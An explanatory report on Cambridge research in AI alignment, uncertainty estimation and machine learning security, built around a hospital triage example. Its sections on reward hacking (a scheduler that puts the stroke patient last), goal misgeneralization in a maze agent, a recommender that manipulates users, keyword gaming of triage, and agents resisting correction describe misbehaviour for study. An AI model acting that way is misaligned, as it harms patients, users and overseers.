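# AI alignment and trustworthy machine learning research in Cambridge's engineering and computer science departments

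## The Cambridge departments, centres and groups, and the ideas they work with

At the University of Cambridge, in England, research on whether AI systems do what people intend, and whether people can depend on them, grew up in separate groups rather than in a department of AI safety. Most of these groups belong to the Department of Engineering or the Department of Computer Science and Technology, which is still customarily called the Computer Laboratory, its old name. Their work draws on three research traditions. *Alignment* is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. *Trustworthy machine learning* is research on making learned systems reliable, explainable and fair. *Machine learning security* is the study of how an adversary can make a learned system fail, and how to prevent it. Much of the Engineering work also rests on probabilistic modelling,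 which means building systems that represent uncertainty as probabilities.

### The Department of Engineering

Machine learning at Cambridge is based in Information Engineering (Division F), one of the engineering department's academic divisions. The university defines the division's subject as the generation, distribution, analysis and use of information in engineering systems, which puts it on the border with computer science. Simon Godsill heads the division. It has four research groups: control theory; speech and vision; signal processing and information theory; and the Computational and Biological Learning Lab (CBL).

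Safety and trust are a small part of this division's work. When the University of Cambridge listed the interests of the division's 35 teaching officers (roughly, lecturers and professors) in mid-2025, only one, Adrian Weller, gave interpretability or ethics as an interest.

One half of the University of Cambridge's *Computational and Biological Learning Laboratory* studies how brains learn, using mathematical models and robotic and virtual-reality experiments on people. The other half builds machines that learn. Rasmussen, the head of the lab, says in *Carl Edward Rasmussen* that they are housed together because understanding human learning and designing better AI both need principled methods based on Bayesian inference, which starts with probabilities over the possible explanations of something and revises them as data come in.

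The Cambridge Machine Learning Group covers the machine-building side of this research. Hernández Lobato (2025), in *PhD positions in Advanced Machine Learning at Cambridge*, put its size at about 40 researchers and named eight academics: Zoubin Ghahramani, Carl Rasmussen, Richard Turner, José Miguel Hernández-Lobato, Adrian Weller, Hong Ge, Miri Zilka and Ayush Tewari. Rasmussen, Hernández-Lobato, Weller, Ge and Zilka are the Cambridge supervisors for a joint doctoral programme with Tübingen, in Germany, for which the group took applications until October 2026. Zilka's permanent post, an assistant professorship in "Responsible Machine Learning", is the newest sign of interest in trust. The University of Cambridge's *Miri Zilka* profile gives its start date as February 2026.

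The Cambridge Machine Learning Group sorts its research under about twenty headings, including fairness, interpretability and reinforcement learning, but none for alignment. CBL did house an alignment research group led by David Krueger, who is now listed as a former member of the Cambridge Machine Learning Group and works at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec.

### The Computer Laboratory

The Computer Laboratory has around 340 people in research, by the University of Cambridge's count, and most of them work in small groups. Two of these groups are the most relevant to what follows.

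Eight academics lead the University of Cambridge's *Security Group*. They work on cybercrime, cryptographic protocols, tamper-resistant hardware, mobile privacy and CHERI, a processor design that limits which parts of memory a program can touch. As of late 2026 none of them lists machine learning as an interest, although the group produced some of the best-known attacks on machine learning systems. Ross Anderson, the professor at the centre of that work, died in 2024, and younger colleagues such as Ilia Shumailov and Nicholas Boucher (now among the University of Cambridge's *Former members*) have moved on. Anderson and his colleagues brought the group's older outlook to machine learning. The University of Cambridge's *Security* researchers study the dependability of whole systems, including the economics of who pays when a system fails as well as the mathematics of codes.

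The laboratory's machine learning group is called ML@CL, and its best-known member is Lawrence, the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning. The group concentrates on what happens to models after they are deployed. One of its programmes looks for technical ways to make large AI systems in use more interpretable, reliable, resilient and fair, and another works on policy, including rules for who controls data. This work is close to what Weller and Zilka do in Engineering, and the two departments share people and funding. Ferenc Huszár trained in the Engineering group and now teaches in the Computer Laboratory. He and Ghahramani lead a publicly funded programme on robust AI across both departments, which paid for the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in Machine Learning (Fixed Term)* post on cooperation between humans and AI.

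### The centres, and the institute in London

The Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) is outside both departments and houses three research centres. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studies dangers that could end in human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) works on the nature, ethics and impact of AI. The Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA) aims to develop AI for human benefit, and is the closest of the three to an engineering group. The centres already existed when ITH launched in November 2023, a date given in CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023).

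Sources can disagree about who currently holds a post at the centres. In May 2026 Bhatt, who builds AI systems for high-stakes use and did a PhD under Weller, described an assistant professorship at ITH and CHIA as a current job, but the page *Umang Bhatt* from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, lists it as a past one.

The Alan Turing Institute (the Turing) is the UK's national institute for data science and AI, based in the British Library in London and separate from the university. Cambridge was one of five universities that founded it in 2015 with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funding body. According to *The Alan Turing Institute* by C2D3, the Cambridge centre that manages the relationship, Cambridge now belongs to a wider network of universities around the institute, which has turned towards defence, the environment and health. Individual ties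 are stronger than this membership suggests. In early 2026 the Turing's chief scientist, Mark Girolami, and its head of safe and ethical AI, Adrian Weller, were both Cambridge engineers. CHIA's *Adrian Weller* also lists Weller as a programme director at CFI, so he connected the Engineering department and the Turing with a humanities-minded centre.

### Who does the work, and who pays

A British research group usually forms around one academic with a permanent contract, who teaches, chooses the research direction and applies for grants. The grants pay for some of the PhD students and for postdocs, who have a doctorate and work on contracts of a few years. The Machine Learning Group has about 40 researchers, including eight academics, so there are roughly four postdocs or students for each academic.

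Two vacancies show how permanent and temporary posts differ. The University of Cambridge's *University Assistant Professor in Machine Learning* (2025) advertised a permanent job in CBL, with a salary of £46,735 to £59,139 and duties that included undergraduate and master's teaching. Toyota part-funded the post, and the university gave priority to candidates well placed to work with Toyota on its data. The university's *Research Associate in Machine Learning (Fixed Term)* (2026) advertised a postdoc job under Turner, working on AI weather forecasts for farmers in Ghana and Senegal. It paid £37,694 to £46,049, and funding was certain only until 31 March 2028, about eighteen months after applications closed.

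A PhD in the Computer Laboratory takes three years, nearly all of it spent on the student's own project; the joint programme with Tübingen takes four. Students are funded by public money from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees EPSRC and the other research councils, and by charitable schemes such as the Gates Cambridge scholarships. Companies also sponsor individual places. MediaTek's British research arm is paying for a doctorate in the University of Cambridge's *Neural Dynamics and Control Group*, probably on measuring uncertainty in neural networks. The university's *EPSRC DLA Studentship with Angstrom AI* (2024) was for work on a start-up's problem in drug chemistry, under a research council scheme. The university also has its own seed money. The *Annual Report 2025-26* of ai@cam, the university-wide AI programme, lists 29 projects it supported that year, mostly applied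 ones in health, conservation and local government.

The arrangement gives academics a lot of freedom over topics, but it leaves those topics vulnerable when people leave. A dozen people can work on a subject funded by one academic's grants, and when that academic leaves, no department is obliged to continue the subject.

### Machine learning, through one hospital

All of these groups work on systems that learn from data. For example, a hospital might want software to help sort patients as they arrive in its emergency department. It has records of past patients' heart rates on arrival and whether each patient needed intensive care within a day. The software computes a score $z = wx + b$, where $x$ is how far the heart rate exceeds 80 beats a minute, in tens of beats, and converts the score into a probability of needing intensive care, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. *Training* means adjusting the numbers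 $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the records.

Suppose one step of training starts from $w = 0.5$ and $b = -2$. The first record is of an adult with a heart rate of 100, so $x = 2$, $z = -1$, and the model puts the chance $p$ of intensive care at 27%. The patient did need it. The usual measure of error, the *loss*, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, here 1.31. Calculus shows that, to reduce the loss, $w$ should rise in proportion to $(1-p)x$ and $b$ in proportion to $(1-p)$. With a step size of 0.1, $w$ becomes about 0.65 and $b$ about −1.93. The same patient now gets 35%, and the loss falls to 1.06. The model is ready for use after this step has been repeated many times for every record.

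A *neural network* stacks many such units in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. This lets the network respond to combinations of inputs, such as a fast pulse that is alarming only alongside low blood pressure. Training works as before, except that each step slightly adjusts millions or billions of weights. Nobody can tell what the network has learned by reading that many numbers.

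Now a parent brings in a healthy baby with a heart rate of 130, which is normal at that age. With the weights from the single step above, $x = 5$ and the model gives a 79% chance of intensive care. The model was trained only on adults' records. Researchers call this *distribution shift*, meaning that the data or situations in use differ from those in training. It is hard to notice here because the output looks the same as a 79% for a seriously ill adult.

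Suppose the hospital now lets the software, which so far has only made predictions, decide whom the doctor sees next. Old records no longer supply a right answer for each case, so the engineers use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program acts, receives a number (the *reward*) and changes to collect more of it. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, $E[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

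The hospital wants patients to recover, but recovery takes months to measure. Waiting times are already recorded, so the engineers set the reward to minus the minutes that patients wait. Suppose three people are in the queue for one doctor: a suspected stroke patient, who will take 60 minutes, and two patients with sprained ankles, who will take 10 minutes each. If the doctor sees the stroke patient first, the three wait 0, 60 and 70 minutes, a total of 130. If the ankle patients go first, the waits are 0, 10 and 20 minutes, a total of 30. Better training therefore makes the system put the stroke patient last more reliably. Recovery is the *true reward*, the score that expresses what the hospital wants, and waiting time is a *proxy reward*, the imperfect score that the training optimizes.

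A *large language model*, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. It is first trained on an enormous quantity of text, using the loss from the heart-rate example. If a nurse's note says "crushing chest pain", training raises the probability the model gives to "pain" after "crushing chest". Developers then train it further, often by reinforcement learning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the reward may come from people's ratings of whole answers. Our hospital could use such a model to read nurses' notes and suggest how urgent each case is. It would then be relying on a second proxy, the ratings, because an answer that raters like may be wrong.

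### Three questions about the same system

An alignment researcher would ask what this triage system is working towards. The ankles-first policy has no bug and nobody has tampered with it, but it does very well at something the hospital did not want. A more capable scheduler would do it even better, which is why alignment researchers tend to worry more about future systems than present ones.

A researcher in trustworthy machine learning would ask whether the staff should rely on the system, and when. They would ask whether, of a hundred patients given a 79% chance of needing intensive care, about 79 do need it, and whether that is as true for women as for men. If the software explains its suggestions, they would also ask whether the explanations help a tired nurse catch the bad ones or only make all of them more persuasive. According to Zilka's University of Cambridge profile, such questions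 matter most when the decision can change a life, the person cannot opt out, protective legislation does not apply and a wrong prediction does serious harm. Zilka has criminal justice and social care in mind, but the condition about opting out also applies to an unconscious patient.

Security researchers ask who would gain if the system failed, and what those people could do to cause the failure. The answer is a *threat model*, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. For example, a patient might have heard that the words "crushing chest pain" move people up the queue. This attacker wants to be seen sooner, knows one phrase and can change only what they tell the nurse. A contractor with access to the training records could do far more. Average accuracy offers little reassurance in either case, because someone who knows how to trigger a fault can do so every time, even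 if it would occur by chance only once in a million arrivals.

These concerns overlap. If one phrase can move a patient up the queue, the model relies too heavily on that phrase, and honest patients who describe the same pain in other words, or in a second language, wait longer. The model is then unreliable and unfair even when nobody is attacking it. Reinforcement learning can also resemble an attack on the reward, because the training process searches for whatever raises the score and will find a gap in the scoring rule about as readily as a hostile person would. All three kinds of researcher also have to deal with distribution shift, which an attacker can cause deliberately but which can also happen by accident, such as when a model is used on a children's ward.

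The remedies are less interchangeable than the problems. A scheduler that no outsider can fool, and that explains every decision clearly and accurately, may still send patients with ankle injuries in first. A perfect reward for the scheduler would not change the 79% for the baby, because a different part of the system, trained on different data, produces that number.

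## Uncertainty: can a model know what it does not know?

The triage model's 79% for a healthy baby looked the same as a 79% for a seriously ill adult, because the model didn't report how well its training data supported each prediction. Cambridge researchers have worked since the 1990s on getting models to report this. Several also argue that it makes a system safer, since the system can hand doubtful cases to a person.

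### Keeping every set of weights that fits

Ordinary training produces a single set of weights, even when others would fit the records equally well. After the training step described earlier, the triage model has $w = 0.65$ and $b = -1.93$, and gives the adult with a heart rate of 100 a 35% chance of intensive care. The weights $w = 0.2$ and $b = -1.03$ also give that adult 35%. For the baby, though, the first pair gives 79% and the second gives 49%. We can't tell from the adult's record which pair is right, but a program that kept both would at least show that their predictions for the baby differ.

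David MacKay, who taught physics and later engineering at Cambridge, worked out a practical way of doing this for neural networks in 1992. It rests on Bayes' rule:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

Here $w$ stands for all the network's weights and $D$ for the training data. The *prior* $p(w)$ is how plausible each set of weights was before the data came in, and $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that those weights give to the data. Dividing by $p(D)$ makes the results add up to one. The outcome, $p(w \mid D)$, is the *posterior*, and a network with such a distribution over its weights is a *Bayesian neural network*. To make a prediction, it averages over all the weights in proportion to their posterior probability:

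$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size, so most of the research since MacKay has been about approximating it.

A *Gaussian process* puts probabilities directly on functions instead of on weights. Carl Rasmussen co-wrote the standard textbook on the subject. The modeller chooses a covariance function, which sets how closely the outputs at two inputs should move together, and the outputs at any collection of inputs then follow a joint bell curve. Suppose the covariance is $e^{-d^2/2}$ for inputs a distance $d$ apart, and we measure the output exactly at one input. The variance at a distance $d$ from that input is then $1 - e^{-d^2}$. This is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, and at a distance of 3 it is almost 1, the value before any measurement. Uncertainty therefore grows automatically with distance from the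 data. Exact calculation becomes very slow on large datasets, but a Bayesian neural network with one hidden layer turns into a Gaussian process as the layer becomes infinitely wide, so researchers can use Gaussian processes to check cruder methods.

### Ignorance and noise

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could remove it. *Aleatoric*, or irreducible, uncertainty comes from noise in what is being predicted. The hospital could not predict perfectly from heart rate alone, however many past patients it had data on, because two patients with the same pulse can have different illnesses.

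For a Bayesian network there is a standard way to separate them. It uses *entropy*, written $H$, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has none. The split is

$$H(y \mid x, D) = E_{p(w \mid D)}\big[H(y \mid x, w)\big] + I(y; w \mid x, D)$$

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, which represents noise. The last term represents ignorance. It is the *mutual information* between the answer and the weights, which is how much we would learn about which weights are right if we knew the answer.

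Suppose the posterior contains two equally plausible models. One gives a patient a 0.99 chance of needing intensive care and the other gives 0.01. The average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each model alone is nearly certain, with an entropy of about 0.08 bits, so the other 0.92 bits or so come from disagreement between the models. If both models give 0.5 instead, the total is still 1 bit, but none of it comes from disagreement. A doctor who saw only the averaged 50% could not tell these cases apart, although collecting more records would help only in the first.

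In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), Houlsby, Huszár, Ghahramani and Lengyel proposed labelling the examples on which plausible models disagree most. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019) applied this method to classifying galaxies and traces the idea back to MacKay. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues separated noisy outcomes from situations the model understands poorly, so that an expert can decide how much a reinforcement learning system should avoid each.

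Mutual information measures disagreement, however, which is not quite the same as ignorance. If a model has no information at all, so that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the total entropy is 1 bit but the mutual information is only 0.28 bits, far below the 0.92 bits for two confident but opposing predictions. Wimmer and colleagues, in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), argue from inconsistencies in these measures that neither the terms nor their sum are suitable measures of uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and finds that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to mean several different things. It proposes starting from the decision at stake and the loss from getting it wrong.

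### Dropout as approximate inference

The best-known Cambridge contribution provided a way to estimate epistemic uncertainty with almost no extra work. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) builds on *dropout*, a technique that engineers already used. During training, dropout sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero on each example, which discourages the network from memorising its data. Engineers usually switch dropout off after training, but Gal, then Ghahramani's PhD student, proposed leaving it on.

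The justification goes as follows. The posterior over the weights $\omega$ is out of reach, so choose a simpler distribution $q(\omega)$ and bring it as close to the posterior as possible, an approach called *variational inference*. For each layer $i$, take a fixed matrix of weights $M_i$ and multiply its columns by random zeros and ones:

$$W_i = M_i\,\mathrm{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_i)$$

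Drawing weights from this $q$ is the same thing as running the network with dropout, keeping each unit with probability $p_i$. Bringing $q$ close to the posterior then means minimising

$$-\int q(\omega)\log p(Y \mid X, \omega)\,d\omega + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big)$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and outputs. The first term measures how badly networks drawn from $q$ fit the data, and a single random draw for each training example estimates it without bias. That estimate is the ordinary dropout loss. The second term penalises $q$ for straying from the prior, and it comes out approximately as a penalty on large weights, which engineers often add anyway under the name of *weight decay*. People who had trained networks with dropout and weight decay had therefore been doing approximate Bayesian inference in a layered ("deep") Gaussian process all along.

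The same input goes through the network $T$ times with different units dropped each time, and the mean of the outputs is the prediction. For a numerical output, the prediction's variance is the variance of the $T$ outputs plus a constant for noise. Gal and Ghahramani found that ten passes could give a reasonable estimate, and the passes can run in parallel.

They first tried this on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the data, an ordinary network confidently predicted a senseless value. With dropout left on, the prediction was just as bad, but the uncertainty around it was large. This uncertainty kept growing with distance from the data when the network used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. It stopped growing with tanh units, whose output levels off. In another test, they rotated a handwritten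 1 in twelve steps. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. Across 100 passes, the scores for the middle images overlapped so widely that the classification as 5 was unreliable.

Dropout gave held-out data a higher probability than both an older variational method and a method from Hernández-Lobato and Ryan Adams on all ten standard regression datasets tested, though some of the margins were small. On Boston house prices, dropout's typical error was 2.97, compared with 3.01 for Hernández-Lobato and Adams's method and 4.32 for the older one. Dropout was also tested in a simulated world where an agent collects red circles and avoids green ones. Choosing actions from a single random pass through the network achieved in 25 batches of training a reward that took the usual exploration method 175 batches, but the single-pass method stopped improving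 after about 1,000.

The estimated uncertainty depends on the dropout rate, which is a weakness if somebody has to pick that rate by hand. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall note that well-calibrated estimates require a search over rates, which takes too much computation for large models and is impossible in reinforcement learning. Their variant of dropout adjusts the rate during training.

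### Explaining a doubt

A nurse who learns that the model's prediction for a patient is uncertain will probably want to know why. In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) introduced what they believed was the first method for explaining the uncertainty in a single prediction. The method, Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), looks for the smallest realistic change to an input that would make a Bayesian neural network's prediction certain.

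The obvious approach is to adjust the input directly in whichever direction reduces the uncertainty fastest. On images this produces faint noise that happens to make the network certain and explains nothing. CLUE therefore uses a second network, a *variational autoencoder*, which compresses an input $x_0$ into a short code $z$ and can turn codes back into realistic inputs $\mu(z)$. Starting from the code for $x_0$, the algorithm adjusts $z$ for at most 35 steps to reduce

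$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \mathcal{H}\big(y \mid \mu(z)\big) + d\big(\mu(z), x_0\big)$$

The first term is the network's uncertainty about the new input, and the second is the new input's distance from the original. The differences between the two inputs are the explanation. In one example from COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the network was unsure about a woman over 45 with a felony charge and one prior conviction. It became certain if the charge was a misdemeanour and she had no prior convictions, or if the charge and conviction stayed the same but the person was a man aged 25 to 45.

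To score explanations without human judges, Antorán and colleagues generated artificial data from a model whose true uncertainty they could calculate. They then measured how much uncertainty each explanation removed relative to the size of its change, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1. For epistemic uncertainty about handwritten digits, CLUE scored 0.26, compared with 0.38 and 0.66 for two alternatives. It was less dominant on simpler data, and ranked first outright in four of the ten comparisons.

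In the user study, each participant saw one case where the network was uncertain and a similar one where it was certain, then predicted whether it would be certain about a third. Participants were right 82.22% of the time when the certain case came from CLUE, 62.22% when other people had picked it, 61.67% when it was chosen at random, and 52.78% when it came from the direct method described above, which is barely better than chance. Each condition had only ten participants, all graduate students in machine learning. They were asked only to predict the network's certainty, so the study doesn't show whether CLUE would help a nurse make a better decision.

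A model's uncertainty about an input can have several explanations, as the COMPAS example shows. Ley, Bhatt and Weller later developed versions of the method that look for distinct explanations and handle groups of uncertain inputs at once, according to abstracts from the University of Cambridge's Machine Learning Group.

### Does doubt make a system safer?

In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), McAllister, Gal and colleagues set out the safety argument for accounting for a model's uncertainty. They imagine a self-driving car approaching a junction as an oncoming car prepares to turn across its path. The camera software misses the other car's indicator. If it passes on only its best guess, the planning software plans for the other car to go straight ahead. Passing on probabilities instead lets the planning software allow for a turn.

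The argument holds only if the model's uncertainty rises when the model is likely to be wrong, the uncertainty is visible before anyone is hurt, and there is a safer alternative, such as deferring to a person.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran tests at Google to see whether a model becomes less confident as it makes more errors. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They then grouped predictions by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, called the *expected calibration error*. The table gives this gap in percentage points for the median distorted test set and for the upper quartile, the value that a quarter of the distorted sets exceeded. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs.

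| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Recalibrated on undistorted data | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Every method got worse as the distortion grew, which is a problem for the safety argument because doubt matters most when inputs are unfamiliar. Some results were worse than those in the table. After training on digits, most methods were confident about images that were not digits. On DNA from a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 90% or more.

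Still, methods that compare several networks held up better than recalibration, and five networks gave most of the benefit of an ensemble, so the premise holds to a degree. The result is mixed for the Cambridge programme, because McAllister and colleagues had preferred Bayesian methods to ensembles, arguing that an ensemble's uncertainties do not necessarily combine meaningfully along a chain of components.

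A sharper criticism came from within Cambridge. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) studied dropout networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no dropout on the inputs. They proved that such a network cannot be more uncertain between two groups of data than it is at the more uncertain of the two. The variance of the output is a constant plus the sum of the units' squared outputs, each multiplied by a positive number. Along any straight line through the input space, each squared output is flat and then curves upwards, or the reverse, so the sum cannot peak between two points. If our hospital trained such a network on newborns and pensioners, with age as the only input, its uncertainty about a thirty-year-old could never exceed the larger of its uncertainties about those two groups.

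Foong and colleagues also proved that networks with two hidden layers can in principle represent any pattern of uncertainty, but training did not find the right one. Between clusters of data, dropout and another common approximation were often about ten times too confident compared with an exact Gaussian process, and adding layers did not help. Even when the researchers started the second approximation from a good solution, further training moved it away from that solution.

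This matters when a model uses its uncertainty to choose what to learn from. On data from ship engines, where dropout had performed as well as other methods in 2015, each method chose 50 further training examples. The Gaussian process ended with an error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 when it learned from random examples. Dropout with one hidden layer ended with an error of 0.69, about three times the 0.22 it reached with random examples.

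Farquhar, Smith and Gal have replied that the other approximation, which treats every weight as independent, becomes less restrictive in deeper networks. They judged it partly by performance on large image benchmarks, whereas Foong and colleagues compared it with the exact answer, so both could be right. The exact calculations did show high uncertainty between the clusters, so the fault lies in the approximations rather than in MacKay's original idea. People still use the approximations because exact calculation usually takes too much computing power.

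A hospital would want a warning that a baby's score is uncertain before the doctor acts on it. *Trust Issues* (2020) tested uncertainty estimates on medical records and concluded that they do not reliably detect patients unlike those in the training data. Someone could also suppress the warning deliberately, because the faint noise that makes direct explanations useless also turns an uncertain prediction into a confident one. Some failures involve no uncertainty in the predictions. The scheduler that sees ankle patients before the stroke patient can predict waiting times with complete confidence. Researchers have tried to estimate uncertainty about the goal itself with ensembles of reward models, which belong under reward hacking.

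A model that is uncertain can defer to a person. In Gal and Ghahramani's example, a post office machine that cannot read a postcode passes the letter to a clerk, and the delay does little harm. A self-driving car at speed has less time to hand over a decision. McAllister and colleagues mention an alarm that tells the passenger to take over, but this helps only if the passenger is awake and has time to act.

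Deferring also uses up people's attention. Antorán and colleagues set aside roughly the most uncertain fifth of cases in their experiments. In an emergency department with 300 arrivals a day, that would be 60 patients, and if the uncertainty estimates are poor, many of them would not be the patients who most need human review. In 2022, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller tried a compromise, a system that defers some cases to an expert and offers a short list of likely answers for the others. In experiments with 120 people, person and machine together performed better with lists than with a single best answer, and participants found the lists more useful when the system also deferred. I think this is the best-supported of the three premises for slow, well-staffed settings, and the weakest for fast ones.

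### Language models

Both the definitions of uncertainty and the methods for estimating it are harder to apply to large language models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives a fair coin toss as a clear example of irreducible uncertainty, since no further training would let a model predict the result with better than 50% accuracy. Most questions are less clear-cut. A well-informed model asked to name a European capital can spread its probability over dozens of correct answers, so high entropy does not necessarily mean that the model lacks knowledge. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) classes such cases as irreducible uncertainty, and contrasts them with a model trained mainly on English that has to work in a language it has seen little of.

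Mutual information was meant to separate these cases, but computing it requires averaging over many plausible sets of weights. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses the same entropy split and reports that no practical estimator of mutual information exists for models of this size, so it substitutes a variance-based approximation. This weakens the case for deferring to a person whenever total entropy is high, because that rule would refer harmless open-ended questions and miss any mistake the model makes consistently.

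*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) aims to estimate whether a model knows enough to answer a given question, which is the estimate a deferral rule needs. It assumes that its curated test questions contain negligible ambiguity, but real users' questions are more ambiguous. There is some evidence that a purpose-built design can separate uncertainty due to missing knowledge from uncertainty due to ambiguity. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) found that its two measures tracked different things, though the ambiguity measure matched human disagreement only where the dataset had recorded that disagreement.

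Other researchers want to change the categories. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way split too crude for language models but keeps it as a conceptual foundation. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025), which cites Gal's Cambridge thesis, argues that epistemic uncertainty should include more than uncertainty about the model's weights. Suppose a patient asks a hospital chatbot whether "the tablets" are safe with alcohol. Neither more training data nor averaging over a thousand sets of weights would reveal which tablets the patient means, but the chatbot could find out by asking.

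## The alignment research group in the Engineering Department

David Krueger, who had trained in deep learning at the University of Montreal, joined CBL as an assistant professor in June 2021 and led a group there until September 2024. The lab's uncertainty researchers wanted models to indicate when a prediction was doubtful, but Krueger was more worried about capable systems that would confidently pursue the wrong goal. On a University of Cambridge page, Krueger gave the broad aim as reducing the risk of human extinction from out-of-control AI.

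### Money, students and chips

The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for work on risks to humanity's long-term future, gave Krueger $200,000 to start the group. In the fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report, Adam Gleave explained that only one academic lab, at Berkeley, then had a critical mass of people doing technical safety research, so many PhD students who cared about the subject ended up in labs that worked on something else. Gleave estimated that graduates of a safety lab would save six months to a year of reading and sorting out their ideas. He would have been even more excited about a lab at Stanford or MIT, and he thought the short-term benefits alone "barely" justified the grant.

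The money was for students and computers. Krueger's job offer had come after many scholarship deadlines, and few scholarships in Britain are open to international students. CBL was also short of GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks. It had around two per student, scattered across small servers and workstations, and a student there told Gleave that the shortage limited experiments and wasted time. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *David Krueger*, a later summary from the same grantmakers, reports that Krueger's own group had fewer than two GPUs per member, none of them state of the art. It also describes the group as one of the first independent alignment groups in Europe.

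The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1,000,000 for the group from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, five times the start-up grant. Up to $120,000 of such money would go back to the Long-Term Future Fund under an agreement between the two funds. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, recommended another $250,000 over four years.

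Some students brought their own funding. Lauro Langosco and Usman Anwar were among the eleven 2022 fellows of Open Philanthropy's Open Phil AI Fellowship, whose awards came to about $1.84 million in total over five years. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, paid half of Anwar's share. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund's July 2021 round.

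Nearly all of these donors already took the risk of extinction from AI seriously, and Tallinn was also funding the Long-Term Future Fund. Gleave had hoped that a university lab would attract researchers from outside effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that had brought many people into AI safety. But the group's income still came largely from people in or near that movement.

Krueger also taught the department's Inference course, with Richard Turner in 2022 and José Miguel Hernández-Lobato in 2023, according to Bhatt, who was a teaching assistant on the course.

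### Turning speculative failures into experiments

In 2021, many of the failures that alignment researchers discussed were still theoretical. *What is David Krueger working on?*, an entry from an AI safety question-and-answer site, describes part of the group's work as "operationalizing" unobserved failures, which means turning them into something researchers can measure.

To test whether a trained agent will skilfully pursue a goal that nobody intended, researchers need a training environment where the intended goal and some other goal lead to the same behaviour, and a test where they lead to different behaviour. In the group's best-known example, the cheese in a maze was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to the top right. An agent that had failed to learn would have wandered about, so the test distinguishes a wrong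 goal from a lack of skill.

In a 2023 University of Cambridge interview, *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?*, Krueger gave another example. An AI in a simulated recommendation system was given the task of matching content to users, but it learned to do well by making the users more predictable instead of finding them the best content. Other work used definitions and proofs, including a formal definition of reward hacking.

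Once this method has produced an agent that reliably goes to the wrong corner, anyone can try to fix it. In 2024 Karim Abdel Sadek, an intern at the group (by then known as KASL, the Krueger AI Safety Lab), was working on a way to reduce this kind of failure, according to the ERA Fellowship's *Our Fellows*. Mazes and proofs also need far less computing than large language models, which probably helped a group with so few GPUs.

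But the researchers choose the setting so that the failure can happen. The maze shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but provides very little evidence of how often systems in real use do. It also leaves out much of what makes the original worry serious, because an agent in a small maze cannot notice that people want to correct it, let alone try to stop them.

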